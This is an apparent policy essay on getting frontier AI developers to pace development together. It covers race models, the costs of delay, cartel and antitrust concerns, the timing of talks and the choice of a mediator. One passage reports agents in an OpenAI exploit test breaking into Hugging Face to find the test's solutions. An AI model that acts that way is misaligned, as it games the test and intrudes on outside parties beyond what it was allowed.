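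The companies may also disagree about L. If A puts it at 400 and B at 200, B will race no matter what A does, and reassuring A won't help until B changes its mind or faces a penalty. Real estimates differ by far more. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that believes many years of slowdown are necessary. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects predictions of catastrophe altogether. Incident reports from every company might narrow these differences, which is one reason to start with the least demanding kind of agreement.

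### When one company is ahead

Unlike A and B, real developers are not equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing adds 0.15 to a player's effective capability, but if a player that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control. C is the harm from that outcome, expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

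In one of the paper's settings, the winner takes everything and the more capable side usually wins. If the two sides are equally capable, the formulas imply that each would pause alongside the other if C were above about 1.6, but would pause alone only if C were above 8.9. Between those values, the two sides face an assurance problem, which the paper calls "Trust".

When the frontrunner leads by 0.2, this region disappears. The frontrunner can pause and still beat a racing laggard 62% of the time, so it will pause alone once C is above about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the frontrunner's pause gives it a chance to overtake. Between these two values the frontrunner pauses and the laggard doesn't, a situation the authors call "Subversion". A mediator would waste time building trust here, because the laggard already knows that the frontrunner will pause and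 races for that reason.

A smaller prize for winning would help. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the laggard's threshold falls from about 3.6 to 2.2. In talks, the leader might offer the laggard access to its safety tools or some of its computing power, or agree to wait until the laggard catches up.

The model describes states rather than companies, allows each only one decision, and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. This doesn't affect the algebra, but the paper also argues that perceptions of the risk are rising, and that argument relies heavily on statements and polls from 2023.

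Roussel and colleagues also expect players to be more willing to pause when they are less sure who is ahead, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. Both could be right, because a company that doesn't know its rank may be more willing to sign and then find it easier to cheat.

### What a delay costs

A company's sales growth can evidently suffer within a single quarter if its models fall behind. The best public evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before listing on the stock market. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Sales growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and attributes much of the slowdown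 to Anthropic's models being less useful in practice than those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a six-week delay might cost. Suppose that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models, and that the delay postpones this growth by six weeks. If sales grow 45% a quarter, the delay would lower them by about 16%, or roughly $2.6 billion in a quarter like the third. The actual loss could be much smaller, since existing models keep selling and the company can improve them in the meantime. It could also be larger if customers move to a rival and stay there.

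Anthropic can afford such a sum, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A long slowdown would be harder to afford, because the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers and owes this money whatever happens to its sales. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Its payments to SpaceXAI alone will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks of those payments come to about $4.3 billion. Anthropic would still use the computers to serve customers during a slowdown, but it would be paying for capacity meant for growth that came later than planned.

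A company that delays a model can lose part of its lead as well as money. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later statement that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

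Anthropic delayed only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by six weeks. Smaller research projects went on and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that new products kept coming out. The prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and a false statement there would have legal consequences, so it is reasonable to believe that a delay took place. But rivals can't tell how much Anthropic gave up.

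OpenAI's pause in September was easier to see from outside because the company halted a product rollout as well as training. It stopped rolling out GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company that halts a finished model loses sales immediately, rather than months later as it would by postponing pre-training. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much its pause cost.

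Anthropic's listing on 19 November, which raised $81 billion, added shareholders who can sell if they dislike a slowdown but can't easily vote out the people who order one. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the people it affects. A falling share price could still make it harder to raise money for more computing power, but so far there is little sign of that pressure. According to Tech Trenches, the shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay became news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

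Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to embedded evaluators, and to everything else only if the whole industry takes part. He also reports that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Limits on AI-run research would therefore affect the part of its business that Anthropic considers most important. Amodei asks for such limits, but in a law that would bind everyone.

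These statements are not entirely reliable. A company lists every risk it can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect itself from lawsuits. Anthropic also has a reason to exaggerate what it loses through restraint when it seeks recognition for it, and to play down the loss when it talks to investors.

### What safety can earn

The evidence that safety earns money is thinner. Customers might pay more for a safer model, but Askell and colleagues point out that they must first be able to tell which model is safer, and few can. Amodei says that customers sometimes push other companies to copy a practice they like, but offers no figures. Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of spending on Vercel, a platform for software developers, even though cheaper open models handled most of the text there in August. These buyers may have chosen Claude for its capability rather than its safety.

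Safeguards can also drive customers away. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents because Claude's guardrails restrict questions about cybersecurity, so it used an open model instead. Common tests with published results would make it easier for customers to reward safety, so an agreement could give companies some of the benefit from safeguards that they can't get alone.

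Insurers could in theory charge safer developers less. Cheaper cover would be useful to Anthropic, which warns that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But it's unclear whether any insurer offers frontier developers such a discount. Askell and colleagues also note that the worst disasters could exceed what an insurer can pay. Premiums would therefore probably reflect the risk of ordinary accidents better than the risk of catastrophes.

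The evidence about recruits is somewhat better. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety practices is self-interested, but the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently care about safety too, although signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a job. For a mediator, it may be enough that executives believe their researchers care, because they will then worry about their company being the only one that refuses the agreement.

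Public buyers could reward safety by making it a condition of contracts, but in the best-known recent case, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove guardrails from its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. That dispute concerned limits on use, and a government might well treat testing or security differently. Still, no company could count on winning government business by being the most cautious.

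### Filling in the map

Rivals also have stakes in each other. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. SpaceXAI collects its monthly fees from a company whose models compete with its own. A slowdown could therefore help one of these companies as a competitor and hurt it as a supplier, and its negotiators may not represent both sides of the business equally. A convener's first draft of the map might look like this:

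| Company | What slowing down could cost | Why it might agree | What to ask in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly all its revenue comes from AI, most of it from recent models | It wants limits that bind every rival | Which limits on AI-run research could its business survive? |
| OpenAI | Its costs have risen faster than its revenue | It has already paused alone and borne the cost | How long could it go without a major release? |
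| Google | Ground in AI, though it has other large businesses | It is helping to plan SAFA | How does it weigh its interests in Anthropic? |
| Meta | Ground in AI, though it has advertising revenue | It could keep control of its own safety work | Which common rules could it accept? |
| SpaceXAI | Time to catch up while its AI business loses money | Musk has endorsed pacing | Would slower rivals rent less computing power? |
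| Open-model developers | Their business model, if rules restrict the release of weights | They could catch up while the leaders wait | What testing could they afford? |

### The charge that agreements protect incumbents

The leading companies have a commercial reason to want some kinds of safety rules. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024.

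David Sacks warns of regulatory capture. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, he argues that rules meant to improve safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Researchers who rely on open models share the concern. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

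The American Conservative goes further and argues that pacing would create a cartel, letting the companies cut their enormous spending without fearing that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. Unlike Sacks's complaint about burdens on newcomers, this objection is that the established companies would profit by competing less with each other.

A convener can test the cartel argument against any proposed term by asking whether the companies would want the term even if their models were perfectly safe. If they would, the term deserves suspicion, though whether it amounts to illegal collusion is a separate legal question. In the worked example, A and B each sell 45 instead of 50 when both slow down, so neither would sign an agreement if there were no risk of disaster. If slowing down also saved each of them 10 in spending, they would end up with 55 and would sign even without that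 risk.

One reply is that open models pose a problem of their own. Amodei argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. This is true regardless of who benefits commercially from the argument, but it is a stronger case for testing models before release than for a ban. OpenAI says it favours openness within a national framework for evaluating models quickly, though it has not explained how this would work.

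A second reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reserves its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic took in that much in under three days in the third quarter. A threshold like this protects most start-ups from the cost of compliance. The American Conservative is skeptical of size limits and cites a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope wanted trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. The comparison is partly fair, because a threshold does not stop large companies from restraining competition among themselves. A revenue threshold also leaves a safety gap, since a developer with few sales could still release a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would address this better, but would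 apply to some small companies.

The best reply to the concern that pacing resembles a cartel depends on whom the pacing binds. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader stops at a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, while a company that is behind continues at full speed until it catches up. An agreement like this would erode the leader's advantage, whereas a cartel would try to protect it. The leader would also be harder to persuade to join.

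Several terms would make the charge largely true:

- The agreement limits everyone's progress in proportion to their present position, so that the ranking can't change.
- It restricts open weights as such, without asking whether a particular model is dangerous.
- The founding companies alone decide which models count as frontier models, and so when a competitor falls under the rules. SAFA's present plan runs this risk.
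- Every developer has to pay for the same expensive tests, whatever its size and whatever its models can do.
- The companies exchange prices or product plans that nobody needs in order to check safety.
- The limits have no end date, and the companies don't have to show that safety work has used the extra time.
- The founders choose and pay the evaluators who judge their competitors. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That contract covers Anthropic's own conduct, but a smaller rival would have good reason to object if the same firm later decided whether it could release a model.

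## When to start talks and who should convene them

Most research on when rivals become willing to negotiate comes from the study of wars. Its best-known idea is ripeness. Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that settlement proposals often circulate for years without effect, and that the parties take them up only when their other options have failed. A convener who starts talks before then will probably fail, however good the terms are.

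### What makes a conflict ripe

A conflict is ripe for talks when both sides believe that they can't win by pressing on, that pressing on is hurting them, and that negotiation might offer a way out. Zartman calls the painful deadlock a mutually hurting stalemate. The two sides needn't suffer equally or for the same reasons. Neither needs a particular solution in mind, only a sense that one exists and that the other side is willing to look for it. A recent or approaching catastrophe often helps, because it shows both sides that things could suddenly get much worse.

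In November 1989, during El Salvador's civil war, the FMLN guerrillas launched their largest offensive and entered the main cities, but failed to set off a popular uprising. The country's elites saw that the army couldn't protect them, and the guerrillas saw that they couldn't bring down the government. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later wrote that serious negotiation became conceivable at this point.

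Ripeness makes talks possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will start them. It also depends entirely on what the parties perceive, so a conflict isn't ripe if they don't see a stalemate, even when it is obvious to everyone else. A mediator can sometimes change their view by pointing out harms they have overlooked.

Several critics call ripeness theory circular, because people tend to declare a moment ripe after the talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness whether or not talks follow. These can include leaders talking of pain and deadlock, or changing their minds about whether a deal is possible. He admits that the theory can't predict when a ripe moment will come.

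His reply is reasonable, but much of his evidence comes from diplomats who wrote their memoirs after they had succeeded, and it is harder to judge the moment as it happens. James Baker, the American secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 and reported that serious talks would have to wait until the parties felt more "urgency and danger". Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the war in Bosnia, called this a crucial misreading. A convener can guard against hindsight by writing down in advance which signs would count for and against an invitation.

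### The summer of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking an OpenAI test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. According to OpenAI, as summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. The incident harmed an outside company, and any developer that runs similar tests could imagine causing one like it.

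The *Pacing the Frontier* statement came out on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It had 1,134 signatories on the day of its release, 267 of them anonymous, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later. The statement must have taken some time to organise, so the break-in may not have prompted it. But one signatory, Dawn Song of Meta, supported her case with the same benchmark that OpenAI's models had been trying to beat.

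By the end of July a convener could have read several signs:

- The present course had begun to hurt at least two rivals. Washington had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.
- Senior people at competing companies had described the same deadlock. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.
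- OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies after it appeared, as Notebookcheck reports. This matters more than the individual signatures, because a chief scientist usually can't commit the company.

However, OpenAI said in its statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi), that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on 11 September Altman said he didn't think developers could push capabilities much further without more progress on safety. When the interviewer asked why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and make a plan, Altman replied, "I think that will happen." In six weeks, OpenAI had moved from expressing a general concern about the future to describing a present problem and a possible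 solution.

Amodei published his own plan the next day. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists its three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Other company heads endorsed a slower pace within hours. A convener who already had contacts at these companies might have known that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were privately discussing a standards body.

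Some signs pointed the other way. Altman had told his staff that it was unclear whether all the other developers would agree to a coordinated pause, according to a Bloomberg report that Oreskovic cites. That same month, Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and Huang dismissed the danger. The developers that wanted to slow down were worried about where the race would lead, but none of them seems to have said that it couldn't win. In *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman (2007) describes a stalemate that is comfortable enough to last because it leaves the future open and forces nobody to make a risky decision. An AI company is in much the same position if it promises to slow down when its rivals do while its sales grow every quarter.

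On balance, the signs in late July justified private, exploratory meetings. By 12 September the moment looked fairly ripe for talks among Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google, but not Meta. The later plan for SAFA and the signing of the Accord can't confirm this judgement, because the companies may have had other reasons for both.

A revised version of the theory, called readiness theory, makes the employees' statement easier to interpret. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, people are ready when they want to end a conflict and are optimistic that negotiation will work, and a conflict is ripe to the extent that a coalition of ready people spans both sides. More than a thousand employees of rival companies make a broad coalition, but they agreed on the need much more than on the means. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried about excessive governance.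 Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. A convener could have used these comments as a first agenda.

### What to do before the moment comes

In his later essay, Zartman argues that ripeness usually grows out of a conflict that has become painful, so it is hard to achieve early enough to prevent a disaster. He gives one encouraging exception, South Africa between 1990 and 1994, where both sides negotiated mainly because they feared a catastrophe ahead. AI developers would also need to negotiate because they fear a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

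Near misses may help make the moment ripe for talks, if every company learns enough about them to imagine itself in the same position. A convener can do most of its work before a crisis by getting to know the people who can commit each company to an agreement and by drafting modest terms on incident reports or common tests. Ripe moments can be short, and Zartman notes that failing to act on one often makes it pass sooner because the parties lose faith in a negotiated solution. A convener who needs three months to find a venue and agree on an invitation list may well be too late.

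Zartman warns that painful pressure can strengthen resistance, especially among people who see their struggle as a moral cause, and that people under pressure often come to think worse of their opponents. An executive who believes that slowing down would hand the future to a reckless rival may respond to public criticism by working faster. A group that campaigns publicly against a company would therefore find it hard to bring that company into confidential talks a week later.

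### Why a mediator's preferences matter

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, uses game theory to argue that a mediator with no preferences about the outcome will often fail to persuade anyone, though many people assume that such a mediator is best. His argument is about two states on the verge of war, but it also works for rival AI developers. Suppose that developer A wants 90 days of outside testing, developer B offers 14, and a mediator is trying to persuade B to offer more.

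1. B would like to concede as little as possible, but it doesn't know whether A would walk away from a small concession.
2. The mediator has some idea of the answer from its own research and contacts. Simply asking A isn't enough, because A might bluff.
3. Suppose the mediator wants a deal and doesn't care about the terms. If it tells B that A will walk away, B will offer more and a deal becomes more likely. The mediator therefore gains by saying so even when it thinks A is bluffing.
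4. B can work this out, so it ignores the warning, even if the warning is true.
5. Now suppose the mediator also likes short testing periods. If it thought that A was bluffing, it would tell B to stand firm, since it would prefer the result. So when it tells B to give way, B has a good reason to believe it.
6. The preference can't be too strong, though. A mediator that cared far more about short tests than B does might tell B to stand firm even when A really was about to leave.

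The figures in Kydd's example show how tempting the lie can be. Two sides dispute something worth 100, of which the first holds 60. If they fight, the first side expects to end up with 40 and lose 30 in the fighting. It sees an even chance that its opponent would rather fight than accept the current division, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. By Kydd's formulas, the first side will propose to keep 50 if it believes the opponent is reluctant to fight, and about 42 if it believes the opponent is willing. A mediator who privately thinks the opponent is reluctant can cut the risk of a fight from 20% to about 3% by claiming the opposite.

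A mediator that would also lose 30 from a fight will always be honest only if it cares about the terms between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as the first side does. A mediator with no preference about the terms is far below this range.

Kydd compares two real attempts. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the Argentines didn't believe it, and Haig admitted his sympathies were with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian sources were warning the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd thinks Milošević could trust Russia's warning because Russia usually sided with Serbia. But by then NATO had bombed Serbia for more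 than two months, which may have persuaded him more than any envoy did. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion mattered little.

In his view, good mediators are rare because the people who know one side best have usually come to share its preferences. A former OpenAI executive might know what OpenAI would accept, but would struggle to convince Anthropic of it.

### Vouching for a rival

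Developers also need to know whether a rival will keep its promises, and Kydd gives different advice on this question. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) describes a mediator that tells each side whether the other is trustworthy. In a one-off negotiation, the mediator is believable only if it would rather see no cooperation than see either side take advantage of the other. A mediator that favours one side or cares only about getting a deal is not credible.

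A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a convener values a kept agreement at 1 and no agreement at 0, and thinks that B will comply with probability q. If the convener loses nothing when an agreement is broken, it gains by vouching for B whenever q is above zero, so A learns nothing from its assurance. If the convener loses 3 when an agreement is broken, vouching is worth q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 75%. A can then take the convener's word as a sign that B is at least 75% likely to comply. A needed the same confidence in the earlier two-developer example when it would lose 400 in a disaster.

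A convener who wants safety above all may fail this test. In the same example, the risk of disaster is 20% if both companies race and 15% if only A slows down. Someone who cares only about this risk would rather A slow down alone than not at all, so they would vouch for B even when certain that B would cheat. Kydd suspects that few mediators like to see either side exploited, but a sincere safety campaigner could have this preference without wishing harm to any company.

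The campaigner's views are more useful for delivering unwelcome news to a company that shares them. If a safety group tells A that B will never accept more than 45 days, A can believe it, because the group would have liked 90 days too. B wouldn't believe the same group if it said that A was about to walk out, but would believe an adviser known to dislike regulation. Two mediators with different sympathies could therefore divide the work, each carrying unwelcome news to the company whose views it shares.

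A safety-minded convener can become more believable when it vouches for a company by explaining why a broken agreement would be worse than none, for example because nobody would trust the next one, and by building a record of advising companies not to sign weak agreements. Kydd finds that a mediator who expects to deal with the same parties again can overcome a limited bias, because it would lose their trust later if it lied now. He compares this to medieval trade fairs, where merchants could ask a private judge whether a prospective partner had honoured earlier contracts. The public scores for how well companies kept their 2023 commitments to the White House could serve a similar purpose, though they measure disclosure better than honesty.

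### How other researchers answer Kydd

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones, both in a model and in historical data on disputes. His definition of impartiality explains much of his disagreement with Kydd. Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care which settlement the parties reach, whereas Rauchhaus's impartial mediator wants a settlement somewhere between the two under discussion. In the testing dispute, this would be someone who thinks 45 days is about right and so has no reason to push either company all the way to the other's position.

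According to Kydd's 2005 paper, biased mediators in a third model, by Smith and Stam, aren't believable about how strong each side is. But Smith and Stam define a biased mediator as one who favours a side and doesn't mind war. They don't consider the kind Kydd recommends, who favours a side but also wants to avoid war. In all three models, a mediator who only wants peace, on any terms, isn't believable.

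In *Biased Mediation*, Kim and Lee (2025) find that parties will accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too strong, and that such a mediator can then promote peace as effectively as an unbiased one. This is reassuring for AI talks, since almost everyone who understands the subject has an opinion about it. The historical evidence is less helpful because it comes from states, and the mediators in one study Kydd cites were often great powers that could also offer rewards or make threats.

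A convener therefore doesn't need to be neutral about AI, as long as the companies understand its preferences, it genuinely dislikes agreements that one side breaks, and it has some information that didn't come from the companies.

### Seven candidates

No candidate has every quality a convener needs. These rough judgements compare them on five:

| Candidate | Trust among developers | Technical skill | Leverage | Confidentiality | Independence |
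|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Uneven | Varies by agency | High | Weak | Independent of the companies, but with aims of its own |
| Government testing institute | Moderate | High | Some, through its government | Moderate | As for its government |
| Industry body | High among members, low outside | High | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Research nonprofit | Depends on its past positions | Often high | Low | Potentially good | Depends on its funders |
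| University or retired statesman | Moderate | High for a university, low for most statesmen | Low | Good | Moderate |
| Small state | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Good | Fairly high |
| Religious body | Moderate | Low without advisers | Moral only | Good | High |

The US government has already convened developers twice, for the commitments of 2023 and for the Accord. It has more leverage than any other possible convener, and executives have suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need its consent to be safe under competition law. Meta and Nvidia have shown that they will sign what it proposes. But Anthropic has good reason not to confide in the government after the June freeze on its models and the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. A Chinese developer would have even more reason not to confide in it.

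The developers also disagree about how much power the government should have. Axios reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, while Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Altman prefers a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. These proposals are about regulation, not mediation, but a convener who promotes one will seem opposed to the others.

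A government testing institute knows things about the models that the companies didn't tell it, which is the kind of independent information Kydd's mediator needs. Nobody seems to have publicly proposed the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as a mediator. Anthropic could fear that what it said in confidence would reach other parts of the US government, and a Chinese developer would probably object to any American institute. The institute would also have to choose between testing a company's models and hearing its private bargaining limits.

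The Frontier Model Forum, the obvious industry body to convene talks, could easily host them on incident reporting because its members already exchange sensitive reports through it. But it would be a poor choice for a dispute between members and outsiders such as Cohere, whose chief executive suspects the leading developers of acting as a cartel.

Among nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI have come closest to mediating, because they helped get employees of rival companies to support a single statement. Getting the companies themselves to accept obligations is harder, but the statement shows that its organisers can reach the right people. Meta would probably object to them as mediators because its chief executive rejects the kind of coordination proposed in the statement, even though Meta's chief AI scientist signed it. A technical nonprofit such as METR might seem less political,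 but Amodei has proposed it as an embedded evaluator, and it could hardly inspect the companies and mediate between them at the same time. The Future of Life Institute has called for a ban on superintelligence, so any developer trying to build it would probably consider the institute too partial to mediate.

A university could offer privacy and technical advice without any power to punish. Herbert Kelman, a scholar who spent years running unofficial workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, argued that unofficial efforts before the Oslo agreement helped each side believe that the other wanted a settlement. AI researchers with no ties to the industry are harder to find, though. Dawn Song is both a professor at Berkeley and a vice-president at Meta, according to The Decoder, so Meta's rivals might well object to a convener that relied on her.

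A retired statesman can get any chief executive to take a call. Condoleezza Rice, for example, is under discussion as a possible head of SAFA. But a Chinese developer would be unlikely to see a former American secretary of state as neutral, and Rice would lose much of her independence if the founding companies employed her. A mediator's reputation also can't make up for bad timing. Zartman cites Jimmy Carter's attempts to mediate in Ethiopia and Sudan, which had no chance because the conflicts weren't ripe.

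Singapore is the most plausible small state to convene talks. In 2025 it hosted AI researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, who agreed on research priorities for AI safety. Agreeing on research is much easier than agreeing to delay a product, but Singapore is at least a place where American and Chinese developers could meet. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could object to giving it a larger role, since Axios reports that the heads of all three want the United States to set the terms, but Singapore could still host private talks.

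In *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, Wiaterek argues for a religious body as mediator. The proposal concerns governments rather than companies, and it starts with small steps, such as a study week for American and Chinese scientists or a forum that meets every six months. The Vatican has experience of mediation, including the 1984 treaty between Chile and Argentina. But it has no formal diplomatic relations with China, which could keep Chinese developers away, and it has no power to enforce anything. Hassabis belongs to its Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which gives the academy a useful contact at Google DeepMind, but OpenAI or Anthropic might object to him helping organise the talks.

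The choice of convener should depend on the agreement. The Forum is probably adequate for an agreement on incident reports among its members. For talks about the pace of development, the companies would do better to divide the work among several outsiders than to look for a single perfect one. A university or a small state could host, with two mediators whose sympathies differ. Technical advisers could supply independent information, and the American government could offer legal protection without sitting in on the private meetings. Nobody has tried this combination with AI developers, and it would take longer to organise than a summons to the White House.

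### Questions to ask before accepting a convener

A company that receives an invitation should put these questions to the convener, and ask for the answers in writing:

- What do you want from these talks, and what would you do if they failed? A convener who can't name a deal it would oppose probably wants one at any price.
- Would you rather have no agreement than one that a company secretly breaks? Have you ever advised anyone not to sign?
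- Who pays you, and can the people who pay see your notes or replace you?
- Can you, or the body you belong to, regulate us, sue us, investigate us or cancel our contracts?
- Could a court or a legislature force you to disclose what we tell you?
- What do you know about our rivals' models and intentions that didn't come from them?
- Which companies have you invited, which have refused, and who decided on the list?
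- Will each company send someone who can commit it? Zartman notes that productive talks need leaders who can deliver their own side's compliance.
- Will the people who hear our bargaining limits later help to write binding rules, inspect us or judge a complaint against us?
- Will you still be dealing with all of us in three years, when a lie told now could cost you our trust?

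## Keeping the talks within competition law

Competition law matters from the first conversation about slowing down, because a court can treat that conversation as evidence of an illegal agreement. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

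### Two ways of judging an agreement

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals made such an agreement, the rivals can't defend it by pointing to its good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition.

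If developers A and B build a shared test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little wrong. If they promise each other not to sell a new model before March, they have agreed to limit what customers can buy. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause takes the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would treat rivals much more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables.

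Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts "ordinarily" condemn limits on output per se. The Court made an exception in that case, applying the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. It still struck down the limits. AI developers would find this exception hard to use, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' agreement.

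Even under the rule of reason, safety is a doubtful defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry can't defend itself by arguing that competition makes it dangerous. In the earlier example of two equal developers, slowing down together cuts their joint sales from 100 to 90 and the risk of disaster from 20% to 5%. A court could count the lost sales against them and disregard the lower risk.

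Felstead accepts that frontier AI may be different. A disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies, and a judge might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before any judge agrees. Customers who win can collect three times their loss, all of it from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement. In clear cartel cases, the Justice Department can prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison.

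### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

The most developed plan for a joint pause dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already on the market, and holds back related research.
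3. The other developers learn of the failure, either from the developer, from a public announcement or through a third party. They pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Companies resume work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

This differs from a general moratorium because developers stop only after a model fails a test. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and which models count as similar. Both definitions matter legally as well as technically, since a broad definition of similarity would let one company's failed test halt much of the industry.

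They describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds that the legal risk varies greatly between them:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little concern because nobody has made an agreement, but a pause by one company achieves little.
- The developers sign a collective agreement to pause under stated conditions. This is the riskiest version, because a court could condemn it per se as a limit on output.
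- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend. But a failed test at A would still stop work at B, so the contracts together have much the same effect as an agreement between A and B.
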